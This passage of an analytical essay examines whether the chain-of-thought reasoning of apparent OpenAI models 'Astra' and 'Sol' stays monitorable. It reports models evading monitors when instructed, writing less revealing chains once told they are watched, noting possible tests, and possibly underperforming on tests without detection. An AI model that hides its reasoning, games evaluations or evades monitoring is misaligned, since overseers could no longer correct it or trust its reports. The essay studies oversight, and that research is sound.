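| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The rise began before Astra, since Sol's figure was already more than nine times GPT-5.5's. In Astra, control rose during reinforcement learning, which is new. The UK AI Security Institute also found a large increase on its own test, where Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Control still weakened over long stretches of reasoning.

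Two of OpenAI's published examples show different kinds of control over the chain of thought. When asked to alternate capital and small letters, Astra worked through a physics problem in that style, and a reader can still follow the whole calculation. When asked not to think about a trivia question, it described a sunlit desk in its chain and then answered correctly. It could leave the question out of the chain entirely because it didn't need a chain to answer it.

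The second kind of control probably depends on how well a model can answer without written reasoning. A model that can solve a problem internally doesn't need the text to work it out, so it can write anything there. This would explain why Astra's control rose along with its ability to answer immediately. It might also explain the March result, if training had made those earlier models rely more on written reasoning without improving their immediate answers much. Nobody has tested this by measuring control and immediate answers at the same checkpoints of an open model.

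### Astra's monitorability

Monitorability is more direct evidence than control, which is only a warning sign. OpenAI measured monitorability with tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues developed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In these tests, a second model reads some or all of what Astra produced and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer.

A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes this mainly to shorter chains that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The difference narrowed when Astra wrote more, though in a few tests its longer chains were still less informative. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while those that saw everything generally did worse. When testers instructed the models to avoid detection, Astra was also more successful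 than Sol, particularly against monitors that couldn't see its actions.

OpenAI reports no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. To test this, OpenAI gave Astra a software task and a secret mathematics problem, chosen to take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve such problems while doing the software task, but a monitor with access to the full record caught it every time. This is good evidence for the necessity argument at roughly Bürger's level 3, where the hidden task itself needs sustained work.

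OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that don't need a written chain of thought. That inference is too strong if the notebook objection is right, and the thyroid results suggest that it sometimes is. When a model solves a mathematics problem in text, the mathematics appears in the text, and the monitor had instructions to look for it. A plan would be harder to recognise if its written part were ordinary work.

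### Ability, inclination and the length of a plan

All the scores for immediate answers measure a model's ability, but they don't show whether it would use that ability against its developers. For Astra, the evidence on ability and the evidence on willingness suggest different conclusions. Most of the worrying monitorability results come from tests in which the model had been told to misbehave. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks with no such instruction, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

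That is only partly reassuring. Astra's chains of thought mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of those tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, and a model may behave better than usual when it accounts for a possible test. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model that reasons less in text may also account for a possible test without writing it down. The more a model can do without written reasoning, the less evidence a harmless-looking chain provides about its intentions.

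There are also signs of an inclination to hide reasoning. In one test, Astra's chains became less revealing when it learned that a monitor was reading them, even though it hadn't been told to hide anything. It was carrying out a forbidden act on the testers' orders, so this isn't a case of a model scheming on its own initiative. In another test, the same information made no noticeable difference.

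How long the misbehaviour has to last matters at least as much. A single covert decision, such as giving a deliberately wrong answer, may take only a few internal steps. Today's models can already do this in one forward pass, and OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model chose to underperform on tests. Models with higher immediate-answer scores can make more complicated decisions this way, but even those with modest scores can make simple ones.

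Sustained scheming needs more, because the model has to keep track of what its overseers know, adjust when something goes wrong and keep each act consistent with earlier ones. Without written notes, it must work all this out again from the visible record whenever it acts. Suppose a plan needs ten such decisions and the model gets each one right 85% of the time. It will get all ten right about 20% of the time. Writing might raise its accuracy to 99% per decision, in which case it would get all ten right about 90% of the time. Notes in a file or a tool call would also help, but a monitor that watches actions can read those.

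Some long-running misbehaviour doesn't need a plan. A model with a consistent bias can make the same sort of choice each time, as the diagnostic models did with a patient's sex, and many slightly bad decisions can add up even if the model makes each one without reference to the others. So the necessity argument gives the most reassurance about adaptive, strategic scheming, less about consistent bias, and almost none about a single simple act.

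### Whether reasoning will stay legible

Late in 2025 the case for optimism was fairly strong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argued that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and that models struggle to suppress information in their chains even when instructed to. The March results supported the claim about suppression. On this view, reasoning training is good for oversight as long as developers put no pressure on the chain and keep the architecture, because the new capability relies on written reasoning that people can read. Korbak named four threats: drift away from readable English, direct pressure on the chain, indirect pressure, and architectures that reason without text.

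*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that if greater capability alone made Astra harder to monitor, chain-of-thought monitoring is unlikely to last another year without active improvement. It adds that something else probably contributed, since the drop in monitorability was larger than earlier trends implied, and suggests that pretraining data may now include many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' chains of thought. According to Tech Brew, Ryan Greenblatt told reporters that Astra's use of a recurrent-depth architecture could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

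Pachocki is somewhere in between. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he and Greenblatt both signed the 2025 position paper. Pachocki still calls the method critical for studying models like Astra, but writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He says this is because models' reasoning is increasingly mixed up with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter without any written reasoning.

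The third reason matters most for the effect of reasoning training. If pretraining improves immediate answers, a developer could leave the written reasoning alone throughout reinforcement learning, and more of the model's thinking would still go unread with each generation. Astra's rising control is weak evidence that reinforcement learning improves immediate answers too. If it does, the training that was supposed to make models write out their reasoning would also be helping them reason without writing it down. Optimists would then have to hope that dangerous plans need far more steps than a forward pass can provide, and that this margin shrinks slowly enough for other methods, such as monitoring activations, to mature. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't yet said what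 the limit is.
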